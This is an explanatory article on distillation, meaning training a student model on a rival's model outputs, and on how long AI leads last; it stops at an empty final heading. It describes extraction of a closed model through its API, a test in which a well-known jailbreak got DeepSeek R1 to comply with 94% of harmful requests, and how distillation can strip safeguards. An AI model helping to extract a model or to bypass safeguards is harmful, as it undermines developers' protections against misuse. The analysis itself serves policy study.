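# Training on a rival's AI outputs, and how long a lead in AI can last

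## How one model is trained on another's outputs

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers developed it to compress a large model into a smaller, cheaper one. Since about 2023, developers of language models have also used it on rivals' models. A developer sends questions to a rival's model, collects the answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. This lets a follower, a developer that is behind, learn from the leader, the developer with the most capable model at the time, without seeing that model's parameters or training data. How much the follower gains affects its lag, the time it takes to reach a level of ability that the leader has already reached, and therefore how long a lead in AI can last.

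The meaning of "distillation" has changed. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the everyday meaning as training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs, and suggests that "synthetic data" would be a better name. From here on, "distillation" means training on another model's text alone, except where probabilities are explicitly mentioned.

### Where a teacher's text can enter

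A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one, and repeats. Training adjusts the model's billions of parameters until those probabilities are useful.

Most developers say little about how they train their models. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception, having released the data and intermediate versions from every stage of training the models described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, was first pre-trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly crawled text, along with scientific papers. During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token and in doing so picks up language, facts and some general reasoning. Text from other models gets in mostly by accident at this stage, since any recent crawl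 of the web contains some.

The team then mid-trained the model on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering. This was the first stage where they deliberately included worked examples. Some of these were reasoning traces, the steps a reasoning model writes out before its answer. A short extra stage then trained the model to handle long documents.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce chosen example answers. People can write these, but the examples for Olmo 3's reasoning version were synthetic and included long reasoning traces. According to Interconnects, a newsletter by Olmo 3 contributor Nathan Lambert, the SFT dataset contained 20 billion tokens, less than half of one percent of the pre-training text. The next stage was preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt. A teacher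 model can write either answer or choose the better one.

The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts tasks, a checker tests the results, and training makes successful attempts more likely. A teacher can supply tasks and grade attempts where no automatic checker exists, but the model in training has to make the attempts itself.

Ettinger and colleagues also reported that the final run took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Training up to the end of the long-document stage took about 47 of those days, and post-training (SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning) took about nine. In this case a teacher's text was used mainly in post-training, so a follower that copied every example answer would still have had to pay for the more expensive earlier stages. The proportions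 differ for the strongest models, which need far more reinforcement learning, but a follower has to do that computation itself too.

### Matching probabilities and matching text

*KDFP* (2026) traces the idea to Buciluă and colleagues, who in 2006 trained small classifiers on data that a larger model had generated. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named it distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), where they trained the student to match the teacher's whole probability distribution. They reasoned that the relative probabilities a model gives to wrong answers show how it generalises. An image classifier, for example, will hardly ever mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is still many times more likely to do that than to mistake the car for a carrot.

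A network first computes a score $z_i$ for each option, called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution, so that the small probabilities become large enough to learn from. Write $P$ for the teacher's probabilities and $Q$ for the student's, with the temperature as a subscript. The student then minimises a loss that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives in this form:

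$$L = \alpha\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}(P_T \,\|\, Q_T) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{CE}(y, Q_1), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's, and is zero when they agree. The second term is the ordinary training loss on the correct answer $y$, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the student gives it. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much each term counts, and Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with most of the weight on matching the teacher. The factor $T^2$ makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures.

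Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vocabulary had only three words and the text so far were "The capital of Australia is".

| Next word | Teacher | Teacher at T = 2 | Student | Push from the teacher's probabilities | Push from one sampled word, "Canberra" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canberra | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.50 | +0.40 | +0.50 |
| Sydney | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.05 | +0.03 | −0.05 |
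| Melbourne | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.45 | −0.43 | −0.45 |

At temperature 1, and with all the weight on the teacher, the loss is 0.90 ln(0.90/0.50) + 0.08 ln(0.08/0.05) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.45), or about 0.50. Training moves each word's score in proportion to the teacher's probability for that word minus the student's. The score for "Canberra" should rise, the score for "Melbourne" should fall a long way, and the score for "Sydney" should rise slightly, because the teacher gives it a probability of 0.08 and the student gives it 0.05.

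Now take the probabilities away. The student sees that the teacher wrote "Canberra" and nothing else. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the target then collapses to 1 on the sampled token and 0 on all others, and the distillation loss turns into that of plain SFT on the teacher's text. For a prompt $x$ and a teacher's answer with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, that is

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\sum_t \ln Q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

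"Sydney" now goes down in the last column of the table, although the student already rated it too low. *SODA* (2026) calls this text-only setting the practical reality for anyone distilling from models such as GPT-5 or Claude, whose APIs (the paid interfaces through which outside software queries a model) return generated text. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) write that token probabilities were widely available early on, until many providers restricted them for fear of extraction. With open-weight models, anyone can download the parameters and so read every probability.

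In principle, a follower that trains on sampled text loses only information per token, so it needs more text to get to the same result. If it sent the same prompt a hundred times, the teacher would write "Canberra" about 90 times, "Sydney" about eight and "Melbourne" about twice, and the average push would be the one in the fifth column. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* makes the general point that sampled text is an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution and leads to the same objective.

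The best-known measurement of that handicap is an old one from speech recognition. Hinton and colleagues trained a model on only 3% of their data. It classified 44.5% of the test audio frames correctly when trained on ordinary labels and 57.0% when trained on a teacher's probabilities. A model trained on all the data with ordinary labels reached 58.9%. In a second experiment, on handwritten digits, they removed every example of the digit 3 from the student's training set. After a correction to a single parameter, the student still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test, because it had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher assigned to 3 when shown other digits. I would not apply these numbers to language models, because the ordinary labels in the speech experiment came from aligned transcripts rather than from a teacher's samples, and a long written answer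 contains thousands of tokens while a label is a single item. But the experiments show that the probabilities can contain a lot of information that the top answer leaves out.

### Whose attempts the student learns from

Text from a teacher has a second weakness, and adding more of it doesn't straightforwardly help. SFT on a teacher's answers is off-policy, meaning that the student trains on text it didn't write, whereas reinforcement learning is on-policy because the student trains on its own attempts. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) describes the mismatch that off-policy training creates. The student learns by continuing sentences that the teacher began, but in use it has to continue its own. An early error then puts it in situations that the teacher's text never covered, where it makes further errors.

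Thinking Machines, a company that sells access to a training service, compares off-policy distillation to watching a chess grandmaster, whose excellent moves occur in positions a novice seldom reaches. Reinforcement learning is like playing alone and hearing only who won. On-policy distillation lies in between, like playing while a coach marks every move. The student writes an answer, the teacher computes the probability of each token, and training makes the student less likely to produce tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. (The usual loss is the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, with teacher and student swapped.) In one example, a small student treated a riddle about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and got it wrong. The heaviest penalties fell on the words that began the mistaken reasoning. The final answer drew no penalty because it followed predictably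 from the earlier words.

Agarwal and colleagues tested on-policy distillation with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 to 800 million, and found gains 1.7 to 2.1 times those of standard distillation on translation, summarisation and arithmetic. The method can also use much less computing than reinforcement learning. In figures from Alibaba's Qwen team, quoted by Thinking Machines, a student scored 55.0% on a mathematics competition after off-policy distillation. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% using 17,920 hours of chip time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% using 1,800 hours. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) applies the method earlier, in mid-training, with a fixed teacher rating the student's sixteen most likely next tokens.

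All of these methods need the teacher's probabilities, so *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) calls them impractical for closed models. Researchers are working on substitutes, including one described in *SODA* that uses adversarial training to bring on-policy learning to teachers that provide only text. For now, only those who hold the teacher's parameters can use the most efficient kind of distillation.

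### What developers use a teacher for

The simplest method is to train the student model on the teacher's answers. Alpaca and Vicuna, two early chat models from 2023, learned to follow instructions this way, though experiments that year raised doubts about how much such training transfers beyond style. Reasoning traces are more useful because, as Libon and colleagues put it, the student learns how to break a problem down as well as what to answer. The Chinese developer DeepSeek fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models using only the text of reasoning traces from its own model, R1.

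A teacher can also write the tasks, as in Self-Instruct, a technique where a model generates new instructions to train on. It can also grade the student's attempts. Without access to the teacher's probabilities, a follower cannot get a score for every token, but it can ask the teacher to grade an attempt against a list of criteria and use the grade as a reward in reinforcement learning. This avoids part of the off-policy problem because the attempts are the student's own. According to Interconnects, most distillation probably consists of using many tokens from a strong model to clean and refine existing data, which can only loosely be called copying.

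Developers routinely do all this with their own models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reviews about a dozen published recipes and finds the practice nearly everywhere. Google trained Gemma 3 with a larger in-house teacher, but some teachers are no bigger than their students. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek pre-trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, trained separate specialists in mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, and then merged them into a single model by on-policy distillation. Nvidia did something similar with more than ten teachers.

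Distillation itself is not controversial. Anthropic called it legitimate and widely used in the same post in which it accused three Chinese labs of distilling its Claude models. The dispute is over distilling a model that belongs to someone else. A model's owner can also do more with the method, because it has the model's output probabilities, its full reasoning traces and as many queries as its chips allow, while a rival usually has only text and has to pay for it. Efficiency figures from in-house distillation are therefore an optimistic guide to what a rival can achieve.

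### Three claims in one

The argument that distillation limits how long a lead can last is really three claims:

1. Copying makes catching up cheap. A follower with access to the leader's outputs reaches the leader's level for much less time and money than the leader spent.
2. Copying cannot carry a follower past the leader. A student of the leader's text gets at most what the leader's model can already do.
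3. The leader cannot stop it. Anyone who sells access to a model gives away the material for copying it.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. If copying is cheap, can't be stopped, and lets a follower overtake the model it copies, leads are short and pass from one developer to another. If copying is cheap but the leader can block it, a lead lasts as long as the leader is willing to lose some customers or show them less of its model's output. If most of the cost of catching up is in pre-training and reinforcement learning that the follower must do itself, catching up is not cheap, and it matters much less whether anyone can close the API.

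Even if training on a teacher model's outputs alone never makes a student model better than its teacher, the developer can train the student further by other means and may overtake the leader that way.

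## The view that copied outputs keep every lead short

On this view, copying a model's outputs is cheap and the leader cannot stop it, so a lead in any new ability lasts only as long as it takes others to collect the model's answers and train on them.

Anthropic made this case in February 2026, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the rapid progress of Chinese labs depends "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". In September the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further in a joint advisory. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes distillation as the core of these firms' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and credits it with much shorter development times and lower training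 costs.

The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are evidence of how hard the firms tried but only indirect evidence of how much ability they gained. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, reaches a similar conclusion by elimination. The United States controls about three quarters of the world's high-end AI computing and China about 15%, so he argues that Chinese labs lack the computing for the trial and error that frontier abilities require, and that distillation very likely explains a large part of their catch-up. He concedes that quantifying its contribution would be complex. His argument also requires the other explanations to be weak, and Anthropic itself names smuggled chips and rented overseas data centres as a second way in which Chinese labs keep up.

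### Why copying costs less than discovery

Developers spend most of their computing on experiments and a smaller share on the final training runs of the models they release, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* puts OpenAI's projected spending on research computing at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. A follower that learns from the finished model benefits from the experiments that worked without paying for the ones that failed. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, a stronger teacher turns part of an "expensive discovery process into a cheaper learning problem".

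To train a coding agent to recover when a test fails, the leader must build practice tasks, pay experts for examples and find out by experiment which mixture of training works. The follower can send its own tasks to the finished agent and keep the successful transcripts as training data. Anthropic says the accused labs sometimes also used Claude to produce the tens of thousands of tasks that reinforcement learning needs.

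Estimates of the saving vary a lot. Elbaum cites a 2023 Stanford project that reached similar instruction-following for $600, against $82,000 to train Meta's Llama. But the Stanford team started from Llama and used an OpenAI model as the teacher, so the $600 came on top of the $82,000. Epoch AI is more careful. It notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and guesses from patchy evidence that distillation can reduce the computing a follower needs severalfold. That would narrow the gap with the leaders without closing it, since Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

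Catching up also gets easier for reasons other than copying. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the technical governance team at MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, examines how much computing it takes to match a level of ability that some model has already reached. It finds that the amount fell by roughly 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025, compared with about three times a year in an earlier study that covered only pre-training. At those rates, a follower that waited four months would need 2.5 to 4 times less computing than the leader did. Better algorithms and published research contribute to that fall along with copying, so the figure is better evidence that catching up gets easier than that copying is the reason.

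On this view, leaders cannot avoid exposure because they sell answers. In Elbaum's account, every answer leaks some of the expensive intelligence behind it to anyone with a subscription. Using a product also shows rivals what to build. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, expects that when a lab first gets a model to learn on the job, others will see how the feature works by using it and will soon reproduce it. SemiAnalysis analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write of the whole industry that "nothing stays secret forever", especially once distillation is involved.

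### How long a copier stays behind

A simple model shows what the argument implies. It is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are round ones. Suppose that a follower makes progress only by copying, and that its student always reaches the teacher's level. Its lag $L$ is then the sum of three delays, and the gap in ability is the leader's yearly progress $r$ multiplied by the lag in years:

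$$L = t_{\text{hold}} + t_{\text{collect}} + t_{\text{train}}, \qquad \text{gap} = r \times L$$

The first delay, $t_{\text{hold}}$, is the time between finishing a model and letting outsiders use it. Cloutier and colleagues put it at 218 days for GPT-4. For Anthropic's Mythos, they count about 114 days until the release of Fable, assuming training ended in mid-February 2026.

A follower can start collecting a new model's outputs almost as soon as the model is released. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. How long collection takes depends on how much text the follower wants and how often it loses its accounts.

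Epoch AI allows roughly three months for a new training run. A follower that already has a good base model may need less, because it can repeat only post-training, which was the short part of Olmo 3's run. This matters for the dispute over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released 37 days after Fable 5. The blog post *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper* (ignacyr, 2026) reports Moonshot's reply that 37 days is too short to train such a model. That is a good answer to the charge that Moonshot built K3 from scratch on Fable's outputs, but a weaker one to the charge that it used them in a late round of post-training.

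The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score for a model's general ability, and frontier models have recently gained close to 15 points a year. At that pace, if the leader sells each model as soon as it is ready, and the follower needs one month to collect the model's outputs and three to train on them, the lag is four months and the gap is 5 points (15 × 4/12). If the leader waits six months before selling each model, the lag grows to ten months and the gap to 12.5 points.

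| Leader's policy | Lag | Gap at 15 points a year | Gap at 30 points a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sells each model at once | 4 months | 5 points | 10 points |
| Holds each model back six months | 10 months | 12.5 points | 25 points |

The last column shows that a lead can be short in time but large in ability. If the pace of progress doubles, for instance because AI systems do more of the research, the follower is still only four months behind, but the gap in ability is twice as large.

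Holding a model back also benefits only those who can use it before its release. The developer and any chosen partners have a model 12.5 points ahead of the copier's. The gap between the models ordinary customers can buy is still 5 points, because the copier starts work on the day of release.

Real progress comes in jumps, so the model gives rough sizes at best. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. That matches the lag in the first row, but the gap is 8 points rather than the 5 shown there.

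The more serious simplification is leaving out what followers discover for themselves. Guarding its outputs can't give a developer a lead longer than the time followers need to reach the same level independently. If a follower could do that in eight months, holding a model back for ten would not put the follower ten months behind. Epoch AI gives two examples of fast independent work. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several labs also had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1, sometimes using several times less computing power.

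### Two policies from one premise

If copying keeps followers close, stopping it should let the leader pull away. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China if they shut down both distillation and Chinese access to American chips. In its favourable scenario, an advance that American labs release in 2028 reaches China in 2029 or 2030. At 15 points a year, that lead would equal 15 to 30 points.

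Chip controls are part of this argument because they also limit copying. A lab with fewer chips takes longer to train on the outputs it has collected, and Anthropic adds that effective distillation requires a minimum amount of computing. If Chinese labs kept up by copying, the controls may have worked all along, even though the labs' progress looks like evidence against them. Elbaum also starts from the premise that the labs kept up by copying, but finds export controls insufficient because no restriction on hardware can stop the flow of outputs. The two positions are compatible. Anthropic's projected lead of 12 to 24 months depends on several policies at once, however, so it doesn't show how much of the lead would come from stopping distillation. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells the model that the labs are accused of copying.

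The technology analyst Ben Thompson, quoted by Willison (2026), calls stopping distillation "nearly impossible" because it consists of querying the API. He proposes a US law barring terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies. Sequoia Capital complains that a Western lab may lawfully train on the outputs of a Chinese open model, while GPT's and Claude's terms prohibit the equivalent use. Under Thompson's law, American companies could train on the leader's outputs with legal permission while foreign companies did so without it, and no developer could stay far ahead on the strength of a model that it sells.

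### Short leads as a safeguard

Some would welcome that prospect, though it is bad for the leader's shareholders. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that labs that achieved superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, suggests that a world with several comparably powerful AI systems tends to be safer than a world with one. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects to a handful of private companies deciding who can work at the frontier. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, thinks having multiple models may reduce the concentration of power.

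These writers are concerned with concentration and openness, and the claim that copied outputs provide the safeguard is an inference from their arguments. It also requires that copying keeps races close and that close races stop anyone from dominating. Patel supplies part of this when he observes that something has so far cancelled every runaway advantage a lab might have had, and suggests poached staff, rumours or reverse engineering as the cause.

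Beren (2026) argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that a developer with a self-improving AI can turn a small lead over its nearest rival into dominance only if the AI's ability doubles in much less time than the length of that lead. Training a successor now takes three to six months, so a four-month lead would allow about one round of improvement before the rival began its own. Beren sees two benefits in a world of many near-equal AIs. Developers get several attempts at making AI safe and can learn from the failures, and a lab that is a few months behind has less reason to race because it loses only some market share rather than everything. He also gives the standard objection, which he has made himself, that competition between AIs may favour those that spend less effort on human interests, even if most of them start out well.

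Copying is also a weak safeguard because it requires access to the leader's outputs. A developer that wanted to pull far ahead could keep its best model inside the company and use it to build the next one. Rivals would then have no outputs from that model to copy, and only independent discovery, leaks and departing staff would limit the lead. Copying therefore restrains a company that makes its money by selling its best model much more than one that is trying to take over.

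A second objection is Anthropic's claim that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, such as refusals to help with biological weapons. This is plausible, because a follower chooses which answers to collect and has little reason to collect refusals. As evidence on Chinese models, Anthropic cites a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which made openly harmful requests using a well-known jailbreak. DeepSeek's R1-0528 went along with 94% of them, while American reference models did so for only 8%. DeepSeek's model clearly had weaker safeguards, but developers can add safeguards to a distilled model, so the cause could just as well be that DeepSeek did less safety training of its own.

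Publishing a model's weights makes this worse, whether or not the model learned from a rival, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. Palladium says Kimi K3 has no monitoring or controls, though it is about as powerful as a proprietary model that the US government had restricted for fear it would be used as a cyber weapon. If K3's power comes from distillation, copying kept a second company close to the leader and also helped give a dangerous ability to anyone with enough chips to run the model.

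### What copying does to the leader's incentives

If rivals can get most of the benefit of a new model within months, going first is less profitable. ignacyr compares the leader to the cyclist at the front of a group, who does the most work and often loses to someone riding just behind. The first company still has to pay for the discovery but has less time to earn the money back.

In *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026), Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, gives reasons to think the loss is smaller than this suggests. He compares the releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. Around K3's release, shares of Zhipu AI fell by 35.1% and those of MiniMax by 17.1%, while futures tied to Anthropic and OpenAI fell by 1.8% and 5.0%. These figures are only suggestive, because other news moved markets in the same days and the futures trade thinly. Taboga interprets them to mean that customers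 pay for the model as part of a service, along with coding tools, reliable capacity, integration with their own systems and a supplier they can hold to a contract, none of which a rival gets by copying outputs. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions when demand for K3 exceeded its capacity.

Usage figures fit this account. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many models, closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% of traffic in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. The number of tokens those models processed each week still grew almost forty times, because the market as a whole grew even faster. That growth may not last, and Taboga notes that the value of these companies' private data from customer conversations depends on whether rivals can recover its benefits by distillation.

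A close race may also leave less time for caution. Anthropic argues that when Chinese labs are level or just behind, companies in both the US and China will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* makes the same point about competing projects in general. Cloutier and colleagues find that the average time between frontier releases fell from 213 days in the first period to 51 in the most recent. But OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with each other, and that rivalry would push them to hurry even if nobody copied their models' outputs.

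In the lag model, testing before release does not shorten the leader's lead over a follower that only copies, since the follower cannot start until the model is out. The pressure to cut testing short comes from rivals' own progress and from the revenue the leader gives up while it waits. Copying adds to this pressure indirectly, by bringing followers close enough that their own research could put them ahead.

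Copying gives the leader a reason to withhold its models. Epoch AI points out that the richest labs could keep their most powerful models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers. Anthropic did something like this in April 2026, when it released Mythos Preview only to selected partners. But Mythos can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own, so fear of copying may not have been the motive.

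Elbaum wants the American government to encourage labs to withhold new models. He proposes that the Pentagon station staff inside the leading labs, get exclusive use of breakthrough models for a period before the public can buy them, and pay the labs an "overmatch premium" for the sales they lose. Since new frontier models arrive every four to six months, he expects the United States would be launching the next generation by the time an adversary had copied the previous one. His proposal would raise $t_{\text{hold}}$ in the model. The military and the developer would then have the longest lead, which is the concentration of power that short leads were supposed to prevent.

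A leader that withholds its best models also makes them harder to check. ignacyr expects the gap between internal and public models to grow, and warns that outside auditors would have little or no chance to examine systems that never leave the lab.

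## The view that copying lets followers catch up but not overtake

A follower that trains on the leader's outputs might get close to the leader's level but never pass it. Epoch AI argues roughly this in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, an essay about developers with around a tenth of the leader's computing power. On this view, copying saves these developers a lot, but probably not enough to make up for the tenfold gap.

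### The ten-fold gap

The figure of ten comes from comparing Anthropic's spending with the combined spending of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, which relies on reporting by The Information. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, took the Chinese figures from stock-market filings. Over a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing and Z.ai $216 million.

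Anthropic's figure is about 11 times the other two combined, 19 times Z.ai's and 29 times MiniMax's. The periods don't match exactly, and Z.ai's figure leaves out computers it owns. Even so, the gap between Anthropic and each of these companies is probably well over tenfold, and the gap with OpenAI is even wider.

Epoch AI considers three ways for a poorer developer to make up the difference:

1. Invent better algorithms and improve its data faster than the leader does.
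2. Reproduce the leader's inventions.
3. Train on the leader's outputs.

Only inventing faster can put a follower ahead, because the other two supply what the leader already has. Epoch AI also asks whether each helps the poorer developer more than the richer one. If both developers become twice as efficient, a ten-fold gap in computing remains ten-fold.

### Inventing faster than the leader

A shortage of computing power can make it easier for a lab to try riskier ideas, because a failed experiment costs less on a small training run. DeepSeek developed MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while generating text, and GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that the Olmo 3 team later built on.

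But testing whether an idea works takes computing power. An Epoch AI survey of algorithmic advances separates those that help at any scale from those that help only with a lot of computing power and can hurt with little. A lab that can run only small experiments might test an advance that needs scale, see no benefit and drop it.

Richer labs can also pay researchers more. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Many of the best-known inventions, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, but Epoch AI concedes that those inventions may not have needed much computing, which makes them weaker evidence. Epoch AI concludes that if there is any difference in how fast labs invent, the richer ones are probably faster.

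### Reproducing the leader's inventions

Once a leader has shown that something can work, others can put all their effort into rebuilding it. Epoch AI estimates that the academics who imitated AlphaFold 2 used about half as much computing power as went into the original, though their program scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

Leaders also get ideas from others. Large labs read the academic literature, study open models and hire from smaller rivals. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI announcing o1. If that's right, rich labs may be the fastest imitators.

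The spending figures are a more direct test of Epoch AI's conclusion, and at first they seem to count against it. Denain and Wu estimate that only 9.6% of OpenAI's $5 billion research computing budget for 2024 went on the final training runs of released models. A follower that somehow knew the results of all the other work could repeat those runs for about a tenth of the total, which would make up for a ten-fold gap without any distillation.

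So the view that followers can't make up a ten-fold gap depends on their having to repeat most of the experiments. The two Chinese companies apparently did. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's research computing and 12.3% of Z.ai's, far less than one would expect if they could skip the experiments. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers three companies, the error bars are wide, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models. Some of the experiments may also have been aimed at inventing new methods rather than rebuilding old ones. But even if MiniMax had put its whole $141 million into final runs, it would have spent less than a third of what OpenAI spent on its final runs.

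### Training on the leader's outputs

Distillation helps followers more than the leader, because only a follower has a stronger teacher available. Epoch AI guesses that distillation gives a several-fold saving when the student keeps a broad range of abilities.

Savings on a single benchmark can be much larger. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into small Qwen models, the apparent saving in pre-training was several-fold on one benchmark and more than a hundred-fold on another. Epoch AI found that spread suspicious, so it looked for cases where the student had kept most of its abilities across many subjects, and found two.

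One is Olmo 3, which used about six times fewer training tokens than the best open-weight models of its size. For models of equal size, computing rises roughly in line with the number of tokens, so this is close to a six-fold saving in pre-training. Epoch AI writes that Olmo 3 outperformed those models on multiple benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues claim less, namely that it narrowed the gap to the best of them, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B. A later version, Olmo 3.1, beats Qwen 3 32B on seven of the 16 benchmarks they list and trails on nine:

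| Benchmark | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.5 | 67.3 |

Epoch AI treats the six-fold figure as an upper bound, because distillation was only one part of a training process that could have saved tokens in other ways. The bound applies to Olmo 3 but may not apply to other models. Olmo 3's reasoning traces came mostly from DeepSeek's R1 and from QwQ-32B, which is no larger than Olmo 3, and a follower copying a much stronger model might save more. Simply copying for longer would not save more, since the Olmo team's model got worse when they fine-tuned it further on Qwen 3 32B's reasoning traces.

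The other case is OpenAI's "mini" models. Judging by how fast they run, Epoch AI thinks they could have several times fewer parameters than the large models OpenAI distilled them from. People preferred GPT-5's answers to GPT-5-mini's only about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

Votes may understate the difference, since many everyday questions are easy enough for both models. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini*, the small model scores 146 on the ECI. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 Pro, the strongest version of GPT-5, a score of 150.5. Epoch AI finds that frontier scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the difference equals about four months of progress. OpenAI also had full access to the teacher model, which a rival would lack.

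Epoch AI has many doubts about this evidence and calls the part on broad abilities "shoddy". It points out that one case saves tokens while the other saves parameters, so it isn't clear how much computing either saves overall. Developers may have tuned distilled models to particular benchmarks, and OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge. A student model also loses more ability as it gets smaller, and Epoch AI would be surprised if one a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.

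Another finding suggests that the saving from copying shrinks near the frontier. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, found that with an existing teacher model, distillation beats ordinary training only up to a certain amount of computing, which depends on the size of the student model. It is unclear whether the same holds for text from a rival's API. If it does, copying helps a developer with a small budget more than one that is close to catching up.

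### Why an instant copier still trails

Even a follower that understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release would have to train its own. Epoch AI allows three months for this, during which a leader improving by 14 points a year gains another 3.5.

A shortage of chips makes the delay longer. Suppose that the leader's run takes a time $T$, that the follower has $k$ times less computing power, and that copying cuts the computing it needs by a factor of $s$. If both devote the same share of their chips to the run, the follower needs

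$$T_{\text{follower}} = T \times \frac{k}{s}$$

If the leader's run takes three months and the follower has a tenth of the resources, the follower needs 30 months if copying saves nothing and seven and a half months if it gives a four-fold saving. With a ten-fold saving, the follower matches the leader's three months, and it needs a larger saving to be faster.

The follower can't accept a very long run either. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because starting later, with improved algorithms and chips, would produce a better model. In this example, a follower whose copying saves only three-fold would need ten months, so it would do better to train a less capable model. Frontier training runs have also lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, which raises $T$ for everyone.

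These figures look too pessimistic, given that the best open-weight models have trailed by four months on average. Their developers may have more chips than MiniMax or Z.ai, or may concentrate them on final training runs. They may also have found their own efficiency improvements.

Followers might instead repeat only post-training. Epoch AI's figure of three months is for rebuilding a leader's inventions, which can mean starting again from pre-training, whereas Olmo 3's post-training took about nine days. The team then continued reinforcement learning for 21 more days on 224 chips, which raised the model's AIME 2025 score from 72.5% to 78.1%. Performance was still improving when they stopped. The minimum lag for a follower that only copies could therefore be weeks, if its base model is good enough.

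### How much depends on computing power

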